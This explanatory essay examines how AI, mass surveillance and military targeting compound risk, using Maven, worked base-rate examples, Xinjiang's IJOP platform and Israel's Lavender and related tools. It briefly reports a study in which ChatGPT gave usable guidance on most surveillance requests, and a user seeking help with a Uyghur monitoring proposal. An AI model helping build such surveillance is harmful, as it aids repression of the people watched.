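# Combining AI, mass surveillance and military force: how the risks compound and why oversight is harder

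## What is being combined, and what it means for risks to compound

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on a whole population or a large group, not only on named suspects. States practise it using cameras, phone records, intercepted messages and data bought from companies. Armed forces and police use some of that data to decide whom to stop, detain or attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps staff sort the data and plan the operations that follow. Military integration means building AI or surveillance data into the systems that armed forces use to plan, choose targets and act.

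Surveillance, weapons and AI each have their own critics and body of law, but the argument about combining them is newer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei describes an AI that could infer the private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, and an automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders. He argues that both could give a government great power while bypassing democratic oversight. Amodei has a stake in this argument because he runs Anthropic, an AI company in open dispute with the Pentagon over these uses. Many in the military see the same tools as a faster way to do lawful work that staff used to do by hand.

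### From a record to an action

Six steps link surveillance, AI and military force: collect data, combine it, infer something from it, choose a person or place, act, and feed the result back into the data. The Maven Smart System, a US military platform for intelligence and targeting, covers nearly all of these steps on one screen. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The user selects the target, compares the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches its effects through the same sensors. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that software ranks,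 flags or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated.

**Collecting** information used to take many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in 1988, according to BStU, the archive that keeps its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, which makes one watcher for every 57 inhabitants. Sensors had replaced much of this labour well before the current generation of AI. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates that covertly tracking one car in the United States for 28 days cost $184,800 using five cars with an agent in each, and $240 using a GPS tracker. The paper quotes Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court, who wrote that before computers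 the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Its figures cover only obtaining the location data, which somebody still had to go through.

AI may also lower the skill needed to conduct surveillance. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), the chatbot gave usable guidance for 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance systems. This figure does not measure whether the guidance led to working systems.

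**Fusing** data means joining records from separate sources into one searchable profile of a person or place. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, told an interviewer that before Maven his analysts spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS adds that some of them worked from printouts from terminals in different locations. The same difficulty gave civilians some protection, since isolated records of purchases and journeys revealed little. Anthropic argued in February 2026, during its dispute, that powerful AI can assemble such scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of a person's life. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) also points to the lack of federal limits on what the US government may do with data it buys. According to The Spokesman-Review, the official case for buying the data is that it can yield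 valuable intelligence on foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals.

Fused data also makes function creep more likely, where a system is used for purposes beyond those it was approved for. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a face-recognition system, as an easier way for riders to pay. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries, reports that by 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests.

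**Inferring** is the step that depended on human labour the longest. The security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which gathers data, from spying, which requires someone to make sense of it. In *AI and Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) wrote that "spying is limited by the need for human labor", and he expected AI to remove that limit. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. In *How AI is revolutionizing how governments conduct surveillance*, Brumfiel (2023) interviewed Mark Munsell of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon. Munsell said his agency had about as many people as before but ever more sensors, and he saw automation as the only way to keep up.

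Inference leads easily to **choosing** whom to watch or target. about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* describes Skynet, a programme the US National Security Agency was already using in 2012 to search mobile-phone data for terrorists' couriers. Analysts trained a machine-learning algorithm to pick out suspicious patterns. Programmes of this type identify new people to watch, some of whom may become drone targets.

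**Acting** on a choice took a lot of clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that an Army corps with Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. This compares the efficiency of a cell in a series of exercises with that of one in a real war, and Probasco publishes no error rates for either. The Army says it wants to make a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. Each person in a cell of 20 would then have 72 seconds per decision. Acting still requires aircraft, munitions, police vans and detention cells, and software saves less there.

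**Feeding back** can make a system better or worse. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm and worked with the developers to improve it. But if officers log every detention as a success, wrongful detentions become examples for the next search.

### The slowest stage

Compounding risk is risk from several systems used together that exceeds the sum of the risks each adds alone. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a state records 1,000,000 people, that its analysts can work through 500 files a month, and that its officers can act against 200 people a month. Since every case must pass through each stage, the output equals the capacity of the slowest one:

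output = min(1,000,000, 500, 200) = 200 people a month

Now let the state buy software for analysis, or automate its action, or do both.

| Files analysed a month | People it can act against a month | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 200 | |
| 100,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 500 | +300 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | +49,800 |

Buying only the analysis software adds nothing, and buying only the automated action adds 300. Buying both adds 49,800, which is 49,500 more than the sum of their separate effects. An official who reviewed either contract by itself would be right to call its effect small.

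The example describes only capacity, and a government able to act against 50,000 people a month may not want to. Real chains also have more than three stages. If one stage is a judge who can hear 300 cases a month, the two purchases together add only 100 people a month, because the judge is now the slowest stage. This is an argument for slow institutions, but they will also come under pressure once everything around them has sped up. If the software improves only a stage that was never the bottleneck, and the other stages stay the same, the combined effect is no greater than the sum of the separate effects.

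### Why a good test gives mostly wrong flags

So far the example counts people acted against, without asking whether they were the right people. Take the same 1,000,000 and suppose that 1,000 of them are real targets, however the state defines that. A test has 99% sensitivity (it flags 99% of the real targets) and 99% specificity (it leaves alone 99% of everybody else). It then gives 990 correct flags, and 1% of the remaining 999,000 people makes 9,990 wrong ones. The chance that a flagged person is a real target is

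990 / (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%.

A wrong flag is a false positive, and this test produces ten for each correct flag, though most people would call it excellent. This happens because the base rate, the share of real targets in the population, is low. When targets are ten times rarer, at 100 in a million, only about 1% of flags are correct, as the campaign group epicenter.works shows in *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*. In computer security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector when real attacks are rare. Police face recognition in Wales flagged 2,470 people as potential criminals, and 2,297 of the flags were wrong, leaving 7% correct, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*.

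Agencies can reduce this problem by searching a narrower group in which targets are more common, demanding stronger evidence before the software raises a flag, or checking each flag a second time. In the example, a second test of the same quality whose errors were unrelated to the first's would leave about 980 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. That improvement depends on the errors being unrelated, and a reviewer who looks at the same data on the same screen and expects the software to be right will tend to repeat its mistakes. How well reviewers do in practice is largely unknown. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard. The only directly relevant result it found came from ten expert reviewers, who accepted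 deceptive threat reports as genuine as often as they accepted authentic ones. That sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

The harm a false positive does depends on what the flag leads to. If it leads to a report, an analyst reads the file, finds nothing and closes it. The analyst loses an hour and the person flagged loses some privacy. If it leads to detention, the person loses days or years, though a court may still release them. A strike kills the person flagged, who was best placed to contest the flag, and perhaps the neighbours, and nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. When 9% of flags are correct, acting on every flag does more good than harm only if the benefit of each correct action is more than ten times the harm of each mistaken one. That may be true of reading files, but it is very hard to defend for killing.

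In the two examples combined, a state that could take only 200 actions a month and picked blindly among its 10,980 flags would act against about 182 wrong people. If it had the capacity to act on every flag, that number would rise to 9,990, which is 55 times as many mistakes from the same test. When staff were scarce, somebody had to sort the flags first, and that sorting caught errors even where no rule required it.

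### Who watches which part

Oversight is the power of a body outside the operating unit to see what the unit does, judge it and stop it. Having a person operate the system is not oversight, and that person may not even control it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists the conditions under which someone formally in charge cannot properly scrutinise the work: it moves too fast, they have no access to the underlying data, or the institution rewards speed over checking.

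Three kinds of overseer have a view of the chain, and each normally sees a different stretch of it.

Privacy and intelligence oversight bodies, such as data-protection authorities, courts that grant warrants and parliamentary committees, see how data is collected and the rules for sharing it, but they seldom learn which records contributed to a particular arrest or strike.

Military lawyers and commanders see the proposed target and weapon, and ask whether the attack is lawful. Probasco describes how, in Maven, the request to strike goes up the chain of command for approval. The request need not include where the data came from or how often flags of that kind turn out to be wrong. Many of these lawyers and commanders also belong to the unit whose work they check, so those who do don't meet the definition of oversight given above.

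AI regulators and procurement officials see a product's documentation, test results and contract terms, but they mostly can't see what a customer later connects it to. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that AI policy has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on how much computing power went into a model. They write that the military uses already in the field are instead in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, where AI can link commercial data on private people to lists of targets.

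Even within one department, each office may see only part of a system. From 2022, one Pentagon office paid for Maven's licences and managed its text functions, while another agency handled its computer vision. A March 2026 memo ordered that Maven be moved to the first office alone, according to CSIS. That office also plays a large part in promoting AI across the armed forces, so the move simplifies management but doesn't add an outside check.

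Sania and colleagues compared six systems and found two ways that systems escape scrutiny. Formal oversight often does not apply to centralised systems run by an executive authority, especially a security or military one, and nobody is clearly responsible for a system spread among many owners. Their example of the second is the licence-plate cameras of the US company Flock Safety, which are in more than 6,000 cities. Police must log a reason for each search, but often log one too vague to audit. Independent evaluators had tested two of the six systems, both non-military. These were British face-recognition vans and a welfare-fraud check in Amsterdam, which the city dropped after audits found bias. The researchers picked documented cases and looked for what enables abuse, leaving what restrains it for later work, so their comparison cannot show how common such failures are.

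States have combined two or three of AI, mass surveillance and military force in Xinjiang, Gaza, the war in Ukraine and the United States. In each case, the questions are whether the combined system did harm that its parts would not have done separately, and whether anyone outside the system could see all of it and stop it.

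## Xinjiang: a police data platform built by a military contractor

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. The authorities there run a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers records on residents and sends officials the names of people it marks as suspicious. Officials investigate those people and have sent many to internment camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

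Violence preceded the crackdown. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), rioters in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government began its "Strike Hard" campaign in 2014. In August 2016 Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's party secretary, and the police began posting procurement notices for the IJOP. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) estimates that officials had already been sending people to the camps since about April, so the platform did not start the internment. Because the new leader and the new database arrived together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the far larger wave of detentions in 2017.

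### What the police app showed

Police and local officials use a phone app to send data to the platform and receive orders from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The version they examined dated from 20 November 2017. They rebuilt many of its screens from the code, and a man who knew the app recognised them. They had no password to log in and did not connect to the platform's servers. Their analysis therefore covers the forms that officials filled in and the kinds of order they could receive, but how the central system selected people remained largely unknown.

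Much of the data came from equipment that people passed every day. Some cameras recognised faces or worked in the dark. "Wi-Fi sniffers" logged the identifying addresses of phones and computers. At some checkpoints, machines called data doors secretly collected identifiers from people's phones as they showed their ID cards. Petrol stations read number plates and made drivers swipe their ID cards, so the system could detect when somebody other than the owner filled up a car. It also received electricity readings and, apparently, details of parcel deliveries.

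Officials entered the rest of the data by hand. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 cadres from government offices and state companies to visit people's homes regularly, where apps prompted them to record details as small as a resident's blood type or the colour of a car. In 2017 an Urumqi businessman had to state on a form for the platform how many times a day he prayed and whether the IJOP had already flagged him. All of this went into one profile under the person's ID number.

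Most of what the app treated as suspicious was legal. Officers received alerts about people who used more electricity than normal, stayed abroad "too long", left their registered district without permission, or drove a car or used a phone registered to someone else. A phone that dropped off the network was also a reason to investigate. The app listed 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks that people use to get round censorship. It also had an entry for people who avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door.

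Human Rights Watch found most of these criteria neutral as to religion and ethnicity, and concluded that the system collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. But the campaign it served imposed its restrictions and camps on Turkic Muslims. Sania and colleagues, who compare six systems, including the IJOP, also cite reports of "Uyghur detection" algorithms connected to cameras that feed the platform.

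The app also told officers to investigate the relatives of people who had gone abroad, could not be reached or had got a new phone number. A woman living abroad, whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin, said an official rang her mother and accused the mother of lying about how long she had had her phone number. Frightened, the mother got a new SIM card using her son's ID and called Aylin with it. The authorities detained both mother and son.

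### From a flag to a camp

The central system sent each officer "investigative missions". If a mission concerned unusual electricity use, the officer visited the home and picked an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer also recorded whether the police should investigate further, and the answer went back to the platform. At checkpoints, the app offered harsher options for people the system had matched: collect their information, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

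Some people stayed out of the camps but could no longer move freely. Alim, a former detainee, told Human Rights Watch that for a week after his release he could go anywhere. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. The police told him that they updated their list every day, and agreed that he should stay at home.

In principle, a visit could clear someone. A police researcher describing a similar data platform in Kashgar prefecture in 2016 said that if a farmer who normally bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would check how he used it and lower the alert if they found nothing wrong. Leaked documents from the following summer describe a much harsher process.

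The China Cables, which ICIJ published with 17 media partners in November 2019, include an operating manual for the camps, four bulletins about the IJOP and a court document. According to *China Cables*, an unsigned guide to the leak, exiled Uyghurs supplied them. Linguists and experts checked the documents for ICIJ. One of them, James Mulvenon, who works for a contractor to US government agencies, said they fitted every template for classified Chinese documents that he had seen. The Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news". Checking format and language can support a document's origin, but it can't confirm that the officials' figures are correct.

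The best figures come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), which lists what four prefectures in southern Xinjiang did with the names they received between 19 and 25 June 2017.

| Outcome | Four prefectures | Kashgar alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 11,165 |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 0 |
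| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 1,033 |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 4,156 |
| Sum of outcomes | 23,993 | 16,354 |
| People flagged | 24,412 | 16,354 |

Within a week, officials had sent 64% of the people flagged to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and criminally detained another 3%. The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. In Kashgar, the listed outcomes account for everyone flagged. Across the four prefectures, 419 people, under 2% of those flagged, are unaccounted for. The English translation contains slips. The prefectures' totals for people flagged add up to 24,612, which doesn't match the overall total, and the row for people not yet detained lists Kashgar twice. The second figure, 825, probably belongs to Kezhou, a neighbouring prefecture.

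Those still free were mostly hard to find or difficult to detain. Some had moved away, and some ID cards belonged to people who had died. Public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". The bulletin told local officials to regard people they could not check as "risks within risks", so a lack of information counted against a person. ICIJ found the same rule across the leaked papers, which told officials to make arrests unless they could rule out the suspicion.

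The officials who checked the flags had good reason not to reject any. The app scored their performance, and during the campaign the authorities also detained officials they judged disloyal. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials thought almost everyone the system identified was worth detaining or interning. That is a fair reading of this bulletin, but the bulletin covers one week in one part of Xinjiang at the height of the campaign, and the local officials who supplied the numbers had a strong incentive to look busy.

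The bulletin also says that prefectures were to choose between criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and monitoring according to the weight of the tags the platform attached to each person. Membership of a supposed gang made the treatment harsher. Officials then had to enter people they considered unreliable back into the platform, so their suspicions became part of the data for the following week.

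Officials could compile a list of people from almost any shared trait. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) describes a search for people who had opened and closed accounts at least three times on the same ID card, which found 4,122. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) concerns 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. In *Bulletin No. 20* (2017), officials ordered screening of everyone in Xinjiang who used the file-sharing app Zapya, a group ICIJ puts at almost 2 million people. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* describes the case of Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old in Urumqi whom the authorities interned after catching him using a file-sharing app. Officials then visited his family six times in one week.

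The camp manual set a minimum stay of one year and required staff to double-lock the dormitory doors. Former inmates have described beatings, rape and other torture.

### Beijing's account

The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centres that prevent terrorism, and denies that they are detention camps. Responding to the leak, its embassy in London said that Xinjiang had thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 and none in the next three years, and that trainees could go home regularly. Xinjiang police say the IJOP helps them fight ordinary crime, and have publicised two cases, one involving a petty thief and the other an unlawful financial transaction.

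The attacks were real, and ICIJ notes reports that dozens of Uyghurs abroad had joined the Islamic State. That threat would give a government reason to watch for returning fighters. But the leaked papers do not define terrorism or extremism, and Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" on only one page of the app. The government's own figures are also hard to reconcile with its claim to target terrorists precisely. In March 2019 it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Bulletin No. 14 records that four prefectures sent more people than that to the camps in a single week.

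If attacks did stop, that would not show that the flags were accurate, because a government that locks up a large part of a population may well catch the few people who planned violence. Outsiders can't easily check whether attacks stopped, because the government tightly controls information about violence in the region.

### How much the AI did

Accounts of the platform differ most over how much it relied on AI. ICIJ wrote that it used AI to select whole categories of residents for detention, and Mulvenon told its reporters that the platform substituted AI for human judgment. But in Human Rights Watch's technical analysis, much of the system appeared to follow simple conditional rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch could not tell to what extent the central system used more advanced methods. Sania and colleagues, drawing on the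 published investigations, similarly describe a system in which the sensors used advanced computer vision but simple rules determined detentions.

The app's face recognition was more limited than initially reported. Human Rights Watch first wrote that the app matched faces using software from Face++, a Chinese company. After the company objected, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code was in the login function and did not work. The app could still compare a face with an ID photo by other means.

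People did most of the remaining work. In addition to the 200,000 visiting cadres, the region had thousands of newly hired security staff. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were "tired and reddened". Sensors and a shared database made it easy to collect and combine records, and the state increased the capacity of the slower stages between record and action by adding people. Human Rights Watch doubted that the state could keep this up for long without more automation.

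Some evidence suggests that the lists mattered little. According to later reports cited by ICIJ, police in some villages had orders to take nearly 40% of the adults. Under such an order, an algorithm affects little more than who is taken first. Maya Wang, the lead researcher on the Human Rights Watch report, called predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression, the South China Morning Post reported. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, argued that the apparent randomness was useful in itself, because people who can't tell what is forbidden will be afraid of everything. A state that wants this effect loses little when its system flags the wrong people.

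The platform let officials run searches that visiting cadres could hardly have managed, such as checking records across a whole region for everyone who had used one ID card for several accounts, or everyone who had applied for papers at a consulate. An ordinary database query can do that without machine learning. There is fairly strong evidence that joined-up data made the detentions wider and faster, but weak evidence that AI drove them.

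### The military link

According to procurement notices, the platform's supplier was a wholly owned subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a major state-owned military contractor. Another company, then wholly owned by CETC, developed the app. In March 2016 CETC announced that it had won a government contract to collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and use it to predict terrorism. CETC did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions.

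The platform's name comes from the armed forces. "Integrated joint operations" translates *yitihua lianhe zuozhan*, and *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, from the German research institute SWP, uses the same phrase for the way the army aims to fight. A history of Chinese doctrine by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, links the concept to a "system of systems" built on shared information. An unnamed expert cited by Human Rights Watch said the doctrine depends on a high-tech network joining command, communications, intelligence and surveillance. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that policing in Xinjiang followed a military model. The IJOP resembles such a network, with sensors feeding a centre that sends orders to units in the field. But a defence company may simply have reused language it knew when naming the platform.

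There is much less evidence that the armed forces use the platform themselves. ICIJ attributes the claim of military use to experts, and Mulvenon called the IJOP a "cybernetic brain" central to China's most advanced police and military strategies. Neither the leaked bulletins nor the app analysis names an army unit as a user. Bulletin No. 9 counts 103 people registered with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that also runs farms and towns. This shows that the search covered the Corps's residents, but not whether the Corps operated the system.

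### Who could have stopped it

The body in charge of the platform also supervised nearly everyone who might have objected to it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that the regional police managed the IJOP, but two years later the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, found that a Communist Party committee, the Political and Legal Affairs Commission, managed it. Elsewhere in China the commission coordinates law enforcement but runs little itself, according to The Japan Times's account of the findings (2021). In Xinjiang it sent "micro clues" about irregular behaviour to the police and neighbourhood committees, according to The Strategist's *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021). Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* adds that the commission oversaw the courts, prosecutors and prisons, and directed the agencies that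 ran the camps.

Oversight bodies elsewhere often fail because each sees only part of the process. In Xinjiang, one body could see the whole process, but it was also giving the orders.

China had laws that should have limited the system. They allowed only investigators working on a specific criminal case to search a phone, and they did not make it a crime to use WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch concluded that many of the practices, perhaps all, broke Chinese law. But there was no independent court to enforce those limits and no free press to expose the breaches, and residents had no formal way to find out what data the platform held on them or to seek redress.

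The only supervision was superiors monitoring their subordinates. The app logged officers' locations when they submitted information and let their superiors follow their work. The IJOP database also included officials, among them any who might have refused to carry out a detention. Officials used the IJOP to analyse cadres suspected of disloyalty, and sent some of them to the camps.

### The system now, and language models

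By 2021 the authorities had removed some visible signs of the police state, according to an Associated Press report cited in The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang*. But Sania and colleagues, who gathered most of their sources in July and August 2025, list the police data platform, the IJOP, among the systems still expanding. They found no published results from its pilot and little information about its safeguards.

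*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), another ASPI report, traces how the use of AI across China is spreading from surveillance and policing into courts and prisons. It also describes work on language models that would analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean text, video and audio (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025). Such tools could take over some of the reading and listening that has required staff who know these languages. The Human Rights Foundation (2025), a campaign group, supported the research.

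OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user the company banned, probably connected to a government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". According to a CNN story carried by KRDO, the tool would have analysed travel movements and police records. The IJOP already did something close to this in 2017. The request does not show that anyone built the tool. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, thought the users hoped AI would make existing surveillance "a little bit better".

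## Gaza: from intercepted phone calls to lists of targets

Israeli intelligence officers have told reporters that the military used surveillance data to help decide whom to bomb in Gaza, whereas officials in Xinjiang used such data mainly to decide whom to intern. The war began after 7 October 2023, when fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and kidnapped 240. By August 2025 Israel's campaign had killed more than 60,000 people in Gaza, most of them civilians, according to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*.

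That article came out of a joint investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft files and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. They described an archive of Palestinian phone calls that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, kept on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure.

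### An archive of everyone's calls

Israel controls the Palestinian phone networks and has long intercepted calls on them. Israel's Unit 8200 could once store only the calls of tens of thousands of people it had defined as suspects, but from 2022 Microsoft's Azure cloud let it keep the calls of millions, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

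Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from early 2021 to late 2024, wanted this because of a wave of attacks in 2015. The attackers, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services, stabbed Israelis or ran them over. Sariel wrote in a book that such a person may not know even a day earlier that he will attack. If nobody can identify the attackers in advance, the only way to have their calls is to record everyone's. The unit normally kept calls for about a month, so when officers became interested in someone, they could listen to that person's earlier calls.

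By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the Guardian equates to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, so it is unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. The unit's slogan was "a million calls an hour". Even if it had collected calls at that rate day and night for a month, the resulting 720 million calls would have to average almost 17 minutes each to fill 200 million hours. The servers probably also held other data, or calls the unit had kept for more than a month.

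Three Unit 8200 sources said officers used the archive to prepare airstrikes. One said that when officers planned to strike someone in a crowded area, they examined the calls of people nearby. Several sources said the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. It did not prevent the attack of 7 October, but one failure doesn't show that it never worked. Other sources described function creep in the West Bank. One said that when the military wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse".

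It is less certain how much the archive contributed to the military's targeting software. The Associated Press (AP), in a story carried by Fortune, reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then cross-check with its own AI targeting systems. The Guardian's sources said officers used the archive alongside those systems, but the sources did not trace any recorded call to a name on a target list.

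The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it operated under international law to counter terrorism. After publication, it added that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later finding that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands.

### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

According to Fortune's (2024) summary of +972's reporting, **Lavender** gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person became a possible target. Lowering that threshold adds weaker matches, so the length of the list depends on the officers' choice as well as the number of militants.

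The head of AI at Unit 8200 described the likely method in a February 2023 presentation about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was Lavender or a closely related system. The developers start with people the military already suspects and a much larger group it hasn't classified. An algorithm learns which traits are more common among the suspects, then searches the larger group for people who share them. Specialists call this positive-unlabelled learning. Its weakness is that the algorithm has no confirmed civilians to learn from, because the larger group mixes civilians with undetected fighters in proportions the developers have to estimate. The developers can't measure false positives without checking people by other means.

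Sariel's book lists traits that might raise a score, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In a war, people lose and borrow phones and move between addresses as they flee, so behaviour that set suspects apart in peacetime becomes common. According to Fortune, the training data also included some civil defence workers, who are civilians.

**The Gospel** proposed buildings as targets, though less is known about how it works. According to Human Rights Watch, which relied on media reports, its target categories include military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

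**"Where's Daddy?"** tracked the phones of people already marked and alerted operators when they reached a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but did not confirm further technical details. It warns that a phone is a poor proxy for a person, because its location data is imprecise and somebody else may be carrying it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, said in 2014 that the United States killed people based on metadata, which records who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. Skynet, the NSA's search for couriers, relied on the same kind of phone data.

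A fourth tool estimated how many civilians remained in an area. Reporters visiting an Israeli command centre in October 2023 saw a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, coloured by how many residents had left. The tool tracked more than a million phones, and officers said it helped them decide what actions they could take and which weapons to use. Knowing where civilians are can save their lives, and the laws of war require attackers to take precautions. But Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and bombing had damaged the phone network. A family whose phones had died could disappear from the count while still in the building, making the block look safer to bomb than it was.

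In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that appeared to come from this system in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

### Who says what about the tools

The evidence that the tools exist is strong, because much of it comes from the Israeli military. The IDF's website described a tool like the Gospel in 2020 and named the Gospel in 2023. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) reports that the IDF did not deny that Lavender exists and described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

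The evidence on how officers used Lavender is weaker. It comes mainly from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine (2024), and Fortune could not verify their accounts. Officers who describe their own unit's conduct have first-hand knowledge and take a risk by speaking, but these six may have seen only some of the teams, and only part of the war. Human Rights Watch found it impossible to document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence, so outsiders can't check the accounts against particular strikes.

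According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the IDF says that the software only advises and that people make the key decisions. This contradicts the officers less directly than it may seem, because a database that cross-references intelligence can also produce scores, and an officer can formally approve every target while barely looking at it.

### 37,000 names, 10% wrong, 20 seconds each

Three figures from the anonymous officers dominate the debate about Lavender. Its list named as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to Fortune. Nover and the Inquirer both give the list's error rate as 10%. One officer said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing (Abraham 2024, *Lavender*).

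If 10% of the people on the list did not belong there, then

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked.

This assumes that the error rate is a share of the list and held throughout it. The officers' figures fit together only if the 10% refers to people the system had marked. "90% accurate" could also mean that the system was wrong about 10% of everybody it scored, but then the base-rate problem would arise. If it had scored a million civilians and wrongly marked 10% of them, it would have produced 100,000 false positives, almost three times the length of the list.

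The 3,700 figure counts people the system marked wrongly, not deaths. The military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people the system had marked correctly. It also depends on what counted as a correct mark. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel defines terrorist groups broadly and has applied the label to Palestinian human rights organisations. If the training data followed such definitions, the system's developers could have counted some civilians as correct marks.

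The error rate also lacks a comparison with human analysts. In an invented example, officers working by hand list 1,000 people and wrongly mark 15% of them, or 150 people. Software with a 10% error rate would be more accurate per name, but on a list of 37,000 it would wrongly mark 3,700 people. A military could truthfully say that its targeting had become more accurate while making almost 25 times as many mistakes.

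At 20 seconds a name, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours. Five officers could finish it in just over a working week.

### When a decision becomes a brief check

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people using digital tools scrutinised the results less, and sometimes kept trusting them even when other information contradicted them. People tend to see a computer as more neutral than a colleague. Time pressure makes automation bias worse, and so does software that gives a score without reasons, because the reviewer has nothing specific to question.

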